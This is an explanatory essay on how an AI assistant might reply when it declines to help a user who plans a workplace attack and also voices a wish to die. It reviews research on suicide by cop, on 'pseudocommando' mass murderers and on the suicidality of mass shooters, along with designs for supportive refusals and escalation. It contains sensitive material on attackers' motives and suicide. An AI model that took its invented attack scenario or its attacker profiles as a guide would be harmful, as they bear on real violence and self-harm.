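# Suicide by cop and AI refusals: should an assistant that declines a violent request also respond to despair?

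## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT decline requests for help with an attack on other people. Some users who ask for such help also say they want to die. Psychiatrists, psychologists and police researchers were studying that combination long before chatbots existed. Their work includes research on suicide by cop, in which a person makes threats or attacks in order to die by police fire, and on the pseudocommando, a mass murderer who plans a public, heavily armed revenge attack and expects to die in it. The question is whether any of this work bears on what an assistant should say after it declines. A coalition of state and local prosecutors is now urging AI companies to expand their safeguards against users who plan gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

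In an invented example, a man tells an AI assistant that his employer has fired him, and he names the people he blames. He writes that what happens to him now doesn't matter because he will not be alive next week. Then he asks for help with a weapon and with the building where he used to work.

Nobody in this debate thinks the assistant should give him that help. The disagreement is over the rest of the reply, and in particular over whether it should take up his remark about next week. (Any reader in crisis can call or text 988 in the United States, at any hour, to reach the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, and can call the local emergency number elsewhere.)

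OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behavior, uses a request for help in harming another person as its example of a conflict between being helpful and preventing harm. The dismissed worker's message is harder to handle because his own life is at risk as well as his former colleagues'. A refusal protects the colleagues only to the extent that he cannot get the same help elsewhere, and it changes neither his plan nor his wish to die.

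### What a refusal is

*PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) defines a refusal as a response that declines to comply with a request. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines it more widely, as any failure, open or implied, to engage with a request in the way the context led the user to expect. This wider definition includes politely changing the subject and giving a helpline number instead of an answer.

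The difference between these definitions matters for the worker because his message contains both a request and a disclosure. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) distinguish refusing harmful assistance from refusing to engage with a person seeking help. An assistant can refuse the harmful request and still engage with the person. The worker is less obviously seeking help than the people they had in mind, who had posted about their own suicidal thoughts or self-harm and had asked for nothing dangerous.

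A hard refusal declines the request and offers nothing else, usually in a single sentence of apology. It comes from training a model to either answer a request in full or refuse it outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this training and proposes replacing it with safe completion, which trains the model to withhold the dangerous part of an answer and give whatever help is safe. The model learns three kinds of reply: a direct answer when the request is harmless, general guidance without actionable detail when the subject is restricted, and a courteous refusal with a reason and constructive alternatives when no part of the request is safe to meet.

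The reward that drives this training is a simple product. One scoring model rates each reply for safety, *s*, and another rates it for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reply earns

*r* = *h* × *s*.

A reply that gave the worker what he asked for would have *s* = 0 and receive no reward, however useful he found it. A bare apology would be perfectly safe (*s* = 1), but if *h* were only 0.1, the reward would also be 0.1. The helpfulness score also has an indirect component, which measures how well a reply serves the user's underlying well-being when it cannot serve the request. So a refusal that also responded to the worker's despair could in principle raise *h* while keeping *s* at 1.

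The written policy in the same paper leans somewhat the other way. When a user states a clear intent to do harm, Yuan and colleagues want the model to disengage and decline courteously, even if the information is general enough to be allowed otherwise. Their example is someone who says he wants to blow up a building and gives no hint of wanting to die. For the worker, it matters a great deal what the model disengages from, because it can stop discussing the weapon and the building and still talk to him.

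### Ideation, intent and homicide-suicide

*Suicide*, a reference page from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), defines suicidal ideation as thinking about, considering or planning suicide. StatPearls' *Suicidal Ideation* (2026), a clinical reference text, describes it as ranging from a general desire to die, with no method or plan, to a detailed plan and a determination to carry it out. Clinicians treat ideation at the upper end of that range as an emergency.

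Suicidal intent is narrower. The *Self-Directed Violence Classification System*, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, requires explicit or implicit evidence that a person wishes to die, means to kill themselves and understands the probable consequences of their actions. Clinicians using the system record suicidal ideation as with intent, without intent or with undetermined intent.

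The worker's remark about next week plainly expresses despair, a term that covers statements of hopelessness, a wish to die, and an intent to die. His intent is harder to judge. He may plan to kill himself, expect police to shoot him, or be saying the most frightening thing he can think of. A cautious clinician with only this message might well record his intent as "undetermined" and then ask him about it, which a hard refusal rules out.

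Homicide-suicide is the killing of one or more people by someone who then dies by suicide. In *A comparative analysis of solitary suicides, suicides following homicide, and suicide pacts*, which uses US death records, Ashley, Kim and colleagues (2023) require the suicide to occur within 24 hours, and they put such deaths at about 2% of suicides. The 24-hour limit is a convention that not all studies follow. Of the studies in *A systematic review of the co-occurrence of self-harm and aggression*, seven use 24 hours and five give no limit.

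Statistics on homicide-suicide may not fit the worker's plan. *Prevalence of Homicide-Suicide Incidents in Greece over 13 Years* notes that most cases involve spouses or intimate partners, and in the American records Ashley and colleagues found interpersonal relationship problems before 80.7% of suicides that followed a homicide, against 32.1% of solitary suicides. A man who wants revenge on a workplace is not the typical case. The definition also requires that the killer's death count as a suicide, which it may not if police shoot him, even if he wanted them to.

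### Four ways to answer the worker

Developers have four broad designs to choose from. All of them withhold the help he asked for.

1. Refusal alone. The assistant says that it won't help with the weapon or the building, and the reply ends there. This is the hard refusal.
2. Refusal plus a helpline number. The reply adds a standard line with the number of a crisis service.
3. Supportive refusal. The assistant declines just as firmly and then responds to the despair directly. It might ask the worker whether he is thinking of killing himself, and whether there is someone who could be with him tonight.
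4. Supportive refusal plus escalation. The worker gets the same reply, and the company or the assistant also brings a person into the case, such as a company reviewer, a crisis worker, a contact he trusts or the police.

The objection to refusal alone is that it may hurt the person who receives it. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) coined the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress, shame or sense of abandonment a user may feel when a safety rule suddenly ends an emotional conversation. They make the same complaint about scripted helpline messages. Their paper is a viewpoint based on attachment theory and users' reports, and they acknowledge the lack of data. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users gave refusals an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07,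 both close to the middle and milder than the theory would suggest. The sample is small, only 13 of the users had met a refusal while seeking support, and all of the users had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Neither paper offers direct evidence about a man seeking a weapon.

A helpline number gives the worker somewhere to turn. NIMH describes the 988 line as confidential support by phone, text or online chat, at any hour. But a number can take the place of a response, and Goel and colleagues warn that a referral by itself may leave the disclosure unaddressed. They class a referral as "deferral", a form of refusal, only when it replaces real engagement with what the person said. A reply that does engage counts as engagement even if it includes the same number. By that test, a supportive refusal can include a helpline number, and usually should. Unlike a deferral, it also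 shows the worker that the assistant noticed his remark about next week.

Barmina and colleagues have built the most explicit version of a supportive refusal. Every reply follows one template:

- a clear but supportive refusal
- a short step to calm the situation or help the person cope, drawn from an established psychological method
- a referral to outside help
- a brief supportive closing

They apply it in five areas of risk, and the worker's message falls into three of them: suicide and self-harm, weapons, and violence. When areas overlap, they instruct the model to address the most acute risk first, which always means suicide and self-harm, and to blend in the strategies for the other areas. But they file each of their 8,019 example prompts under a single area, so a model trained on those prompts gets little explicit guidance on handling a mixture. Putting suicide first is also open to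 dispute when the user has just named the people he blames.

Ni and Yang's own proposal takes several exchanges. The assistant acknowledges the distress, explains in plain words that a safety rule limits what it can discuss, and offers two to four safe options, such as drafting a message to someone the user trusts. This suits a person who stays to talk, but the worker may close the window as soon as he reads the word "can't", so the first reply may be the only one he sees.

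If the assistant gives a helpline number or refuses supportively, the worker still decides whether anyone else hears of his plan. Escalation lets other people, such as a reviewer who reads the conversation or an officer who comes to his door, decide what happens next, possibly against his wishes. That may save lives, including his, but escalating by mistake would do far more harm than offering a kind sentence he didn't need.

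### The argument for responding

The case for answering the despair as well as refusing the request rests on four premises.

1. The wish to die is often part of the motive for the attack.
2. Brief contact can change that wish.
3. An assistant can recognise the wish well enough to act on it.
4. Responding to it neither weakens the refusal nor adds harm.

If all four hold, an assistant that only refuses misses a chance to make both the suicide and the attack less likely. They play different roles in the argument, which depends on some more than others.

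The first premise links the worker's safety to his colleagues' safety. *Suicide by Cop and Civil Liability for Police* (2023), a forensic psychiatry review, describes suicide by cop as outward aggression in the service of self-destruction. If that fits the worker, easing his wish to die removes a reason for the attack. But he might mainly want revenge and be willing to die for it, in which case easing his despair could leave his desire for revenge intact. The assistant would still have a reason to respond, since his life matters too, but that reason applies to any suicidal user and gives no grounds to expect less violence.

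The important word in the second premise is "brief". An assistant has only text and may get just one message, while a crisis negotiator may have hours and can speak to the person.

How strict the third premise is depends on the design. The worker is an easy case because he says outright that he will not be alive. Another user might mention hopelessness on Monday and ask an ordinary-looking question about a building on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives this as the reason for training its models to read later requests in light of earlier signs of distress. A novelist whom the assistant mistakes for the worker loses a few seconds to a supportive refusal, but the same mistake could end very badly if the assistant escalates to the police, so "well enough to act" has to be a much stricter standard for escalation.

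The fourth premise contains two worries. One is that an assistant which keeps talking gives the worker more chances to bargain for the details it has withheld. The other is that its sympathy will validate the wrong thing. Ni and Yang offer, as a model of validation, the line "It makes sense that you'd feel overwhelmed after all you've been through." For most people in distress, that is harmless and probably kind. But the worker has just listed the people he blames for what he has been through, and he could easily hear the line as agreement. Goel and colleagues call this kind of failure "uncritical affirmation" and score replies for it.

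All four premises are claims about how people and machines behave, so evidence can support or weaken them. Later sections test each one, starting with how often people who provoke the police intend to die.

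## Suicide by cop: what counts as a case and how common it is

The idea behind suicide by cop is a generation older than the phrase. In the 1950s the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang reviewed police files on 588 consecutive criminal homicides in Philadelphia. In 150 of them, or 26%, the victim had been the first to use a deadly weapon or strike a blow. Wolfgang called these victim-precipitated homicides and thought their victims were prone to suicide. *Suicide by Cop and Civil Liability for Police* quotes him as writing that such a man "commits suicide indirectly by provoking another person to kill him."

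Wolfgang studied criminal killings, which later writers sometimes miss. *Suicide by Cop: A Psychiatric Phenomenon*, a case report from Howard University Hospital, mistakenly describes all 588 as shootings by police, which makes his 26% look like an early estimate of suicide by cop. His method also had a weakness that later research inherited. He could learn from the files who struck first, but he had to infer from that what the victim wanted. A man who throws the first punch may want to die, or he may be drunk and expect to win.

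Karl Harris, a former California police officer, reportedly coined the phrase "suicide by cop" in 1983, according to *Suicide By Cop?* (Selbin, 2025), a law professor's attack on how police and courts use the idea. The first medical case report followed in 1985, and many definitions have appeared since. Most require that the person does something dangerous and that he does it so police will kill him. *Suicide by Cop Among Officer-Involved Shooting Cases* (Mohandie, Meloy and Collins, 2009) requires an apparent risk of serious injury or death and an intent to make police shoot and kill. Witnesses and physical evidence can often establish what the person did. Intent is harder to establish because it is a fact about someone's mind, and in about half of the study's cases the person had died and could not be interviewed.

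### Why the estimates run from 11% to 36%

The strictest of the well-known counts comes from Los Angeles County. Hutson, Anglin, Yarbrough and colleagues (1998), in *Suicide by cop*, reviewed every officer-involved shooting that the sheriff's department investigated from 1987 to 1997, 437 in all by Selbin's account. They counted a case only if there was evidence of four things:

- the person was suicidal
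- he specifically wanted officers to shoot him
- he had a lethal weapon, or something that looked like one
- he intentionally escalated the encounter and provoked them to shoot

Forty-six shootings (11%) met all four conditions. The share was 13% among justifiable homicides by officers. All but one of the 46 people were men, and 39% of the cases involved domestic violence. The median time from the officers' arrival to the shooting was 15 minutes.

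Mohandie and his co-authors found a rate three times as high. Their researchers read files on 707 shootings from 1998 to 2006 and classified 256 (36%) as attempted or completed suicide by cop. The files came from more than 90 agencies in the United States and Canada, according to *New study yields best profile yet of suicide-by-cop offenders and their threat*, a Force Science News newsletter article for police. The researchers coded each case on 110 variables and treated 29 as indicators of suicide by cop. In another 5% of the shootings, the person was suicidal but was not known to want police to kill them.

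In a 2016 review of 18 publications from 1994 to 2014, the psychologists Patton and Fremouw concluded that at least 10% of police shootings in the United States were suicide by cop, with higher rates in hostage and barricade incidents (cited in Weiss, 2023, *Criminal Justice Outcomes of Suicide by Cop Survivors*).

Part of the gap between 11% and 36% comes from the definitions. The Los Angeles rule requires every piece of evidence on its list, so a shooting with no record of what the person wanted is counted as not suicide by cop. A longer list of indicators gives a case more ways to qualify. The samples also differ. Hutson's group studied every shooting in one jurisdiction over a decade, while the 2009 sample was nonrandom and depended on which agencies took part. Measuring how much each difference matters would require applying both sets of criteria to the same files.

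Estimates of how common suicide by cop is can triple depending on how researchers treat cases with missing information. For *Suicide by Cop* (1998), Kennedy, Homant and Hupp collected newspaper reports of 240 police shootings and had two experienced officers rate each one. The officers saw a probable or possible suicidal motive in 16%. Most of the reports had too little detail to judge, though, and among the 80 that had enough, the share was 46%. Both percentages come from nearly the same incidents, about three dozen, divided by different totals. Selbin treats the width of that range as a warning about the research. A kinder reading is that the study showed how much the answer depends on what we assume about the less detailed reports. The 16% figure is right only if none of those shootings involved a suicidal motive, and the 46% figure only if such motives were as common in them as in the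 rest. Reporters probably write more about a shooting when the dead man behaved strangely, so 46% is likely too high.

The safest summary of this evidence is "at least one in ten." US police kill more than a thousand people in a typical year, by Selbin's figures. If the same share of those deaths were suicides by cop, there would be about a hundred a year.

It is much less clear whether the number is rising. Mohandie's team took their 36% as confirming a trend found in earlier research. But California has trained its officers on the concept since at least 1998, as Selbin points out, and officers who have learned the term are more likely to use it in their reports.

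### Who the subjects were and whom they hurt

The 2009 study remains the fullest description of the people involved. Only 12 of the 256 were women (Mohandie and Meloy, 2011, *Suicide by Cop Among Female Subjects in Officer-Involved Shooting Cases*). The average age was 35. More than half were unemployed, and 14%, like the dismissed worker, had lost a job within the previous six months. Nearly three-quarters had relationship problems. Sixty-two percent had a confirmed or probable history of mental health problems, but only 16% had a known earlier suicide attempt.

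Eighty-seven percent voiced suicidal intent before or during the incident. That figure overstates the chance of catching such people early because it includes statements made during the incident. Sixty-one percent talked about suicide at that point, mostly to the officers. Force Science News reports that nearly half had told no one beforehand, so no friend or doctor could have heard it from them, and a chatbot could have only if they had told it and nobody else.

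The researchers judged the decision to die spontaneous rather than planned in 81% of the cases. (The abstract in the US Justice Department's online library is garbled on this point and seems to mean the reverse.) Mohandie's explanation is that a man whose life is already going badly does something that draws the police, and their arrival triggers the decision. Only 8% of the cases began as a call about a suicidal person. Officers more often came because of domestic violence or a family disturbance.

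In about a third of the incidents, an officer or bystander was injured or killed, and nearly half of the subjects harmed or tried to harm civilians. Mohandie and his co-authors concluded that suicidal people pose a greater risk of violence to others than people who aren't suicidal. But they compared these subjects only with other people in police shootings, so their data can't support a claim about suicidal people in general, most of whom are never involved in one.

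### What happened to the survivors

Police killed 51% of the subjects in the 2009 study, so almost half lived. Weiss looked at how courts had treated people like them and found about 50 American appellate decisions between 2002 and 2022 that mentioned suicide by cop. Defenses based on mental illness mostly failed because suicide by cop, by definition, involves knowingly and deliberately threatening officers in order to be shot. That is close to what the law requires for guilt, however desperate the person was.

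One of the cases has much in common with the worker's. A California school custodian lost his job in 2014 and began drinking heavily. He texted a friend that he was trying to get drunk enough to kill himself, and the friend asked police to check on him. According to the court record, the custodian told the officers through the door that he would have to get them to do it for him, then fired shots and held out for six hours. He testified that he was not aiming at anyone. The judge excluded the evidence of his mental illness because it bore only on his motive, and the custodian received a sentence of about 33 years.

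A few defendants did better. An army recruiter in Michigan with post-traumatic stress ran toward officers shouting for them to shoot him, and they subdued him without gunfire. The prosecutor and the officers agreed to drop the charges of assault with intent to murder, and a veterans' court took the case. If he kept to treatment and supervision, the remaining weapons charge would be dropped or reduced to a misdemeanor. Weiss would like to see more outcomes like this, but he acknowledges that appeals are a poor guide to how often they occur. Diverted cases and most guilty pleas rarely reach an appellate court.

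The worker wrote that he won't be alive next week, but based on these figures, he could about as easily survive and face decades in prison.

### Four hard cases for the definition

Studies disagree about whether to count someone who doesn't care whether he dies. Kennedy and his co-authors rate a shooting as a "possible" suicide if the person acts as though he doesn't care whether officers kill him. Hutson's second criterion excludes him because he doesn't specifically want them to. Homant and Kennedy (2000), in *Suicide by police*, sorted 143 incidents into types, including "criminal interventions", in which the person prefers death to submission. According to Selbin, these were 12% of the total.

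The stricter rule is better here. A robber who would rather die than go to prison would presumably prefer escape to both, so he has little wish to die, and relieving it would do little for him. The worker's remark about next week fits indifference to death almost as well as a wish to be killed.

Incidents involving intoxication are harder to classify because intoxication is so common. More than half of the people in the studies that Weiss surveys were intoxicated at the time. Drinking can bring out a suicidal wish, but it can also make a man ignore orders and wave his arms, which may look like provocation to a frightened officer. None of the definitions above has a rule for telling these apart. What he said while sober would help to settle it, and so would any sign that he understood officers were likely to shoot. The custodian counts as a case under this test because he told his friend why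 he was drinking. A drunk man's refusal to put something down shouldn't be enough on its own to count as a case.

People with psychosis may or may not meet the intent requirement. In 1800 James Hadfield, a brain-injured veteran, fired a shot near King George III in a London theater. He believed that his death would bring a thousand years of peace, provided he did not kill himself, and he expected the crowd to kill him for the attack. His reasons were delusional, but he wanted to die and attacked the king to bring that about, so he meets the intent requirement even though no police were involved. A man who attacks officers because he believes they are demons may have no wish to die. Classification therefore depends on the content of the delusion, which is hard to establish after the person has died.

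Cases in which the person changes his mind have been the most difficult in court. In 2004 a San Francisco officer shot and killed Cammerin Boyd after a car chase. The officer testified that Boyd had reached into his vehicle as if for a weapon, while other witnesses said he had raised his hands to surrender. When Boyd's family sued, a psychiatrist testifying for the city called the death suicide by cop. When lawyers raised evidence that Boyd had begged not to be killed, she answered that people in such cases may be ambivalent, or may be playing cat and mouse with the police.

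Selbin objects that on this reasoning, a plea to live and a plea to die would both be evidence of suicide. He is right, and a classification is of little use if surrender can't count against it. The psychiatrist conceded under cross-examination that a man shot while simply standing with his hands up would not be a case. The classification should depend on the person's intent at the moment of the shooting. Someone who provokes the police, then changes his mind and surrenders, has abandoned a suicide attempt. If an officer then shoots him, his earlier wish to die doesn't make the killing a suicide. But the psychiatrist is right that suicidal people are generally ambivalent, and that is the main reason to think talking to them might help.

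### Objections to the research

The most serious objection is that researchers infer intent after the fact. In *Forcing the Police to Open Fire*, McKenzie (2006) criticized researchers for starting with a death and working backwards, and argued that the analysis should center on the person's intention. He also wanted to drop the term "suicide by cop" because of its emotional overtones. In a 1998 study of 15 people who had allegedly provoked police into killing them, three forensic pathologists in Portland, Oregon, disagreed about the manner of death.

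Written evidence of intent is also rare. Selbin counts one suicide note among Hutson's 46 cases. In the 2009 study, about 14% left a note, and only four people wrote that they wanted police to kill them. For comparison, Selbin gives a rate of roughly 25% for notes in suicides generally.

One fair reply is that people who decide on the spot don't write notes. Some survivors have also confirmed the motive. In five case reports that Weiss summarizes in his earlier article on civil liability, every survivor said he had acted in order to be killed. Several had a legal reason to say so because they were mounting a defense, though it seldom helped them. The lack of a note doesn't rule out error, though. If investigators wrongly labeled an ordinary police shooting as suicide by cop, the file would look just like that of a spontaneous case, with no plan, note or earlier talk of suicide. Some unknown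 part of the 81% could be such errors.

A related complaint is that most of the evidence comes from the police. Selbin quotes a chief psychologist of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, who told colleagues in 2006 that a finding of suicide by cop could mean the difference between significant liability and none. The psychologist advised officers on collecting evidence for such a finding. Selbin also reports that Black people were heavily overrepresented in two Los Angeles studies, and that the researchers did not comment on this.

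The researchers' files included witness statements, photographs and videotapes as well as officers' accounts, according to Wiley's *'Suicide by cop' phenomenon occurring in over a third...* (2009), a release from the journal's publisher. Raters also tend to agree on what counts as a case. Homant and Kennedy's two judges reached a reliability of 0.87 on that question, where 1 would be perfect, but only 0.58 when they sorted cases into nine subtypes. Two raters can read a file the same way even if the officer who wrote it got the events wrong.

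The third problem is what the studies leave out. If officers talk a man down and nobody fires, he never enters a database of shootings. Mohandie's team admitted this, and suggested that people whom officers had talked down might be less determined to die or might have different disorders. A later study by Jordan, Panza and Dempsey went looking for them. It covered 419 incidents from 2010 to 2015 that the Los Angeles Police Department's Mental Evaluation Unit, which pairs officers with clinicians, had recorded as suicide by cop. Police Chief Magazine's *Suicide by Cop* (2021) sets its results beside those of the 2009 study:

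| | 2009 study of shootings | Los Angeles mental health unit |
|---|---|---|
| Police used lethal force | 92% | 2% |
| Subject died | 51% | 1% |
| Officer injured | 16% | under 1% |
| Subject hospitalized | 7% | 82% |

A study limited to shootings would have included only seven of those 419 incidents. The Los Angeles subjects resembled those in the 2009 sample in age, sex and mental health history, which suggests that the two groups overlap. But the Los Angeles subjects were less often armed or aggressive, and officers could count someone who had only said that he wanted police to kill him. A specialist team handled these incidents, so the Los Angeles sample probably overrepresents calmer cases, just as the 2009 sample overrepresents violent ones. The Los Angeles records partly answer the complaint about police files, because officers had no shooting to justify in nearly all of the incidents.

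The remaining objection is that the label exists to excuse shootings. James Fyfe, an authority on police use of force, wrote in 2000 that in his experience the label was more often a "post hoc justification for sloppy police work" than a valid explanation. The history of the 2009 study lends his complaint some support. Mohandie began it after testifying for the defense of a California narcotics agent who had shot a fleeing man who turned out to be unarmed. Mohandie offered nearly two dozen reasons for considering the case suicide by cop, and the jury acquitted the agent.

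Kennedy and his co-authors had already answered this charge. They wrote that even an unambiguous suicide by cop doesn't clear the officer, because officers must still make reasonable attempts to avoid deadly force. This seems right, since police can be wrong to kill a man even if he wants them to. It also means the two sides disagree less about whether suicide by cop happens than about how the term is used. Selbin accepts that people occasionally try to make officers kill them, and McKenzie, though he criticized the data, thought it might happen more often than people supposed.

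### What this says about the motive for an attack

The first premise, that the wish to die is often part of the motive for an attack, is true of suicide by cop by definition, so counting cases can't confirm it. The 11% and 36% figures estimate how many people in police shootings wanted to die. Testing the premise would require a different figure, the share of people planning to attack others who want to die.

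Research establishes that a wish to die and a willingness to hurt others can go together. Collins (2019), in *A look at suicide by cop in officer-involved shootings*, calls it a myth that people are less dangerous to others the more suicidal they are. In Denmark and Norway in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, some suicidal people who regarded suicide as a sin killed someone else solely to receive the death penalty. This happened often enough that lawmakers abolished the death penalty for people who killed for this reason. Of the five modern survivors who said they had acted in order to be killed, one was in a case in which two civilians died.

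The typical subject in these studies is a man in a sudden crisis, often at home, who mainly threatens the officers who have just arrived. Most subjects are not mass attackers. Collins, who co-wrote the 2009 study, contrasts the emotional, reactive violence of suicide by cop with the planned, purposeful violence of a mass murderer.

At best, the worker resembles the minority who planned their encounters, but even they wanted something from the police, whereas his quarrel is with his former employer. Research on people who provoke the police can't show whether his death is the purpose of the attack or only a consequence of it.

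## The pseudocommando: grievance, revenge and an expected death

Forensic psychiatrists have also studied men who plan an attack on the public and don't expect to survive it. The dismissed worker is more like these men than like most people who provoke the police, because he has a grievance, a target and time to prepare. Their motives are therefore better evidence of what motivates him, though researchers have examined very few such men closely.

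*Mass, Serial and Sensational Homicides* (Dietz, 1986) named three common types of mass murderer: family annihilators, killers whose methods let them escape, and pseudocommandos. The pseudocommando acts "after long deliberation", usually in daytime, and has no plan to get away. According to *Differentiating Forms of Mass Murder*, a later attempt at classification, the name fits because such men imagine themselves as military types.

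Paul Mullen, a forensic psychiatrist at Monash University in Australia, has had unusual access to pseudocommandos. In 2004 he described five whom police had caught before they could die, and he called their crimes "autogenic", or self-generated, massacres. Knoll (2010), in *The “Pseudocommando” Mass Murderer*, summarizes what they had in common. Other children had bullied or excluded them, and they grew into suspicious, rigid loners who blamed other people for their troubles. Their brooding over past humiliations turned into fantasies of violent revenge. They seemed to "welcome death" and thought it would bring them fame.

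In *Mass Homicide*, Cantor, Mullen and Alpers (2000) had already reconstructed seven such attacks in Australia, New Zealand and Britain between 1987 and 1996. All seven killers either intended to die or were prepared to. Only one had received treatment for depression, and none showed the guilt and worthlessness typical of severe depression. Cantor and his co-authors saw more "resentment and despair" in them than sadness. Mullen had interviewed two of the seven, so his own five may well include them.

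The seven had also been losing important parts of their lives. One had just had to leave the army, the only career he had wanted. Another had fallen out with his only friend, and at least four were broke or deep in debt. The worker's dismissal fits this pattern, but so do the lives of many people who never hurt anyone. Cantor and his co-authors say the men's personalities and histories are too ordinary to explain or predict what they did.

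### How revenge comes to include the avenger's death

Knoll, a forensic psychiatrist, gives the fullest account, in five steps, of how a man goes from a grievance to an attack in which he expects to die.

1. He comes to see his disappointments as deliberate harm and keeps a mental file of them. Dietz called such men "collectors of injustice".
2. He envies the people he blames. Knoll thinks he envies their ability to enjoy what they have more than the things themselves, and wants to destroy that enjoyment.
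3. He finds relief in fantasies of revenge, which make him feel powerful and blameless. Anger also makes it hard to think about anything else, so he keeps returning to them.
4. Reality keeps intruding, and the fantasies stop protecting him from his own shame. He decides that nothing matters. Here Knoll borrows the "escape theory" of suicide, in which people seek death to get away from a painful awareness of themselves.
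5. He feels that he is already dead, so losing his body seems a small matter. He accepts that he will die, starts to prepare, and composes a final message.

In this account the willingness to die comes late, after the grievance. That seems to count against the first premise of the case for responding, that the wish to die is part of the motive. But Knoll also treats a man's attachment to his own life as an obstacle to the attack, and thinks despair helps him overcome it. If Knoll is right, the premise can survive in a weaker form, because relieving the despair would give the man something to lose again and could make an attack less likely even when revenge is the whole motive.

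Knoll suggests that past some point of nihilism, offers of help do little for a man, and he may meet empathy with "suspicion, defensiveness, and contempt". This is a warning to anyone designing a supportive refusal, but it is a hypothesis, drawn partly from observing prisoners, and Knoll doesn't say how to tell whether a man has passed that point.

The rest of the theory is hard to test. Knoll's second article, also from 2010, applies it to the final messages of the gunmen at Virginia Tech in 2007 and in Binghamton, New York, in 2009. The Virginia Tech message is full of envy, and its writer presents his death as a heroic sacrifice. The Binghamton letter contains little envy. It describes almost two decades of persecution by undercover police, which Knoll takes to be delusional. Knoll suggests that the man's choice of victims, immigrants who were learning English as he had been, may be the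 "missing expression of envy". If envy in a letter supports the theory, and the choice of victims can stand in for envy when the letter lacks it, no letter could count against the theory.

Knoll calls his readings working hypotheses and notes that he examined neither man. He also observes that the most publicized mass killings are the least representative, which is a problem for a type that psychiatrists built largely from notorious cases. Mullen did examine his subjects, but they had all survived, and men who survive may differ from those who make sure they die. They also explained themselves after the event, when some had a reputation to protect.

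The two articles show that people with very different psychologies can carry out the same kind of attack. Knoll suspects a major psychotic disorder in the Binghamton gunman and mainly a personality disorder in the other gunman. An assistant therefore can't assume that every aggrieved man who asks for a weapon fits the textbook description.

### Suicide by cop, family killings and ideological attacks

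Unlike most people in the 2009 study of suicide by cop, a pseudocommando plans for weeks or months and picks victims other than the police. He usually expects the police to end the attack. The two categories overlap when he also wants them to kill him. One of the seven killers, in the New Zealand village of Aramoana, came out of a house shooting and shouted at police to kill him, and they did.

Most homicide-suicides are killings of a spouse or partner. Knoll puts the pseudocommando in the rarer "adversarial" type, in which the victims are outside the family. This type includes disgruntled students, patients, litigants and former employees, so the worker fits here. The division isn't exact, since some pseudocommandos also kill relatives. The Hungerford gunman, in England in 1987, killed his mother as well as people outside his family.

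An ideological attacker may expect to die without being clinically suicidal. CNA (2024), an American research organization, cites a study by Freilich and colleagues of far-right and jihadi attacks in the United States, in which suicide attackers were no more likely than other attackers to have attempted suicide before. If a man dies for a cause, relieving his despair may do little because he may not feel much of it.

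It can be hard to tell whether a man has a cause or only a grievance with a cause attached. The Norwegian who killed 77 people in 2011 published a manifesto of almost 1,500 pages and targeted the government and the youth wing of a political party. Knoll still counts him as a pseudocommando in a later article, Psychiatric Times' *The “Pseudocommando” Mass Murderer*, arguing that a real commando risks death for something outside himself, while a pseudocommando sacrifices himself for his own glory. That may be true of this man, but the classification then depends on a psychiatrist's opinion of his sincerity.

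### How many mass attackers are suicidal

The newest figures come from The Violence Project, a database run by the criminologists Jillian Peterson and James Densley. It covers American shootings since 1966 in which someone killed at least four people in a public place, excluding those connected to domestic disputes or other crimes such as robbery. *Trends and Recommendations* (Peterson and Densley, 2026) reports on 202 shooters, of whom 35.5% died by suicide during the attack and another 20% provoked police into killing them. The combined share is more than half, far higher than in most other homicides.

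Broader definitions of mass murder give lower figures. The criminologist Adam Lankford compared 242 American mass murders from 2006 to 2014, including family killings. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that 31% of the killers died, four-fifths of them by suicide. Older killers were more likely to die, and those with an accomplice were less likely to. Lankford thinks the accomplice's presence may hold a man back from arranging his own death. If so, other kinds of contact might also change such a wish, but an accomplice is very different from ordinary social support, and men who act with one may have different aims to begin with.

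Estimates of how many school shooters are suicidal depend on whether researchers count suicidal thoughts and behavior or only deaths by suicide. CNA cites Secret Service research in which at least 78% of school shooters from 1974 to 2000 had suicidal thoughts or behavior before the attack. Tacticalscience reports in *Two Variables Explain the Suicide School Shooter* that 40 of the 253 juvenile school shooters studied by Sanders and colleagues (2025) died by suicide.

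| Sample | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 202 US public mass shooters, 1966–2025 | Died by suicide during the attack | 35.5% |
| The same 202 | Provoked police into killing them | 20% |
| Killers in 242 US mass murders, 2006–2014 | Died, by suicide or otherwise | 31% |
| School shooters, 1974–2000 | Suicidal thoughts or behavior beforehand | at least 78% |
| 253 juvenile school shooters | Died by suicide | 16% |

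Writers often quote a larger figure, about 70%, from The Violence Project. Its *Mass Shooter Database* page gives 69% under the label "prior suicidality" and describes this as a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. But the National Institute of Justice, which funded the database, reports that 30% of the shooters were suicidal before the attack and a further 39% were suicidal during it. The website's label therefore seems to more than double the share with a known history.

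The difference matters because only the 30% had given some sign that another person could have responded to. For the 39%, the evidence of a wish to die may come mostly from the attack itself. The Violence Project reported in 2021, on its *Health and Mental Health* page, that 84% of the shooters who intended to die did so. This is weak evidence of their determination, because researchers infer intent partly from the death itself, which makes a high figure close to guaranteed.

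Even fewer seem to have put the wish into words. *Seasonality of Mass Shooting Events and Deaths by Suicide* (2026) cites a study in which 40.5% of American mass shooters from 2000 to 2019 killed themselves or tried to, nearly double the share in the previous two decades. About 15% of those who attempted suicide had earlier expressed suicidal ideation, compared with 3% of those who made no attempt. The true figures are surely higher, because public records miss many private remarks. Still, most of these men left no record of having told anyone. The worker did express the wish, so he belongs to a minority that an assistant has some chance of reaching.

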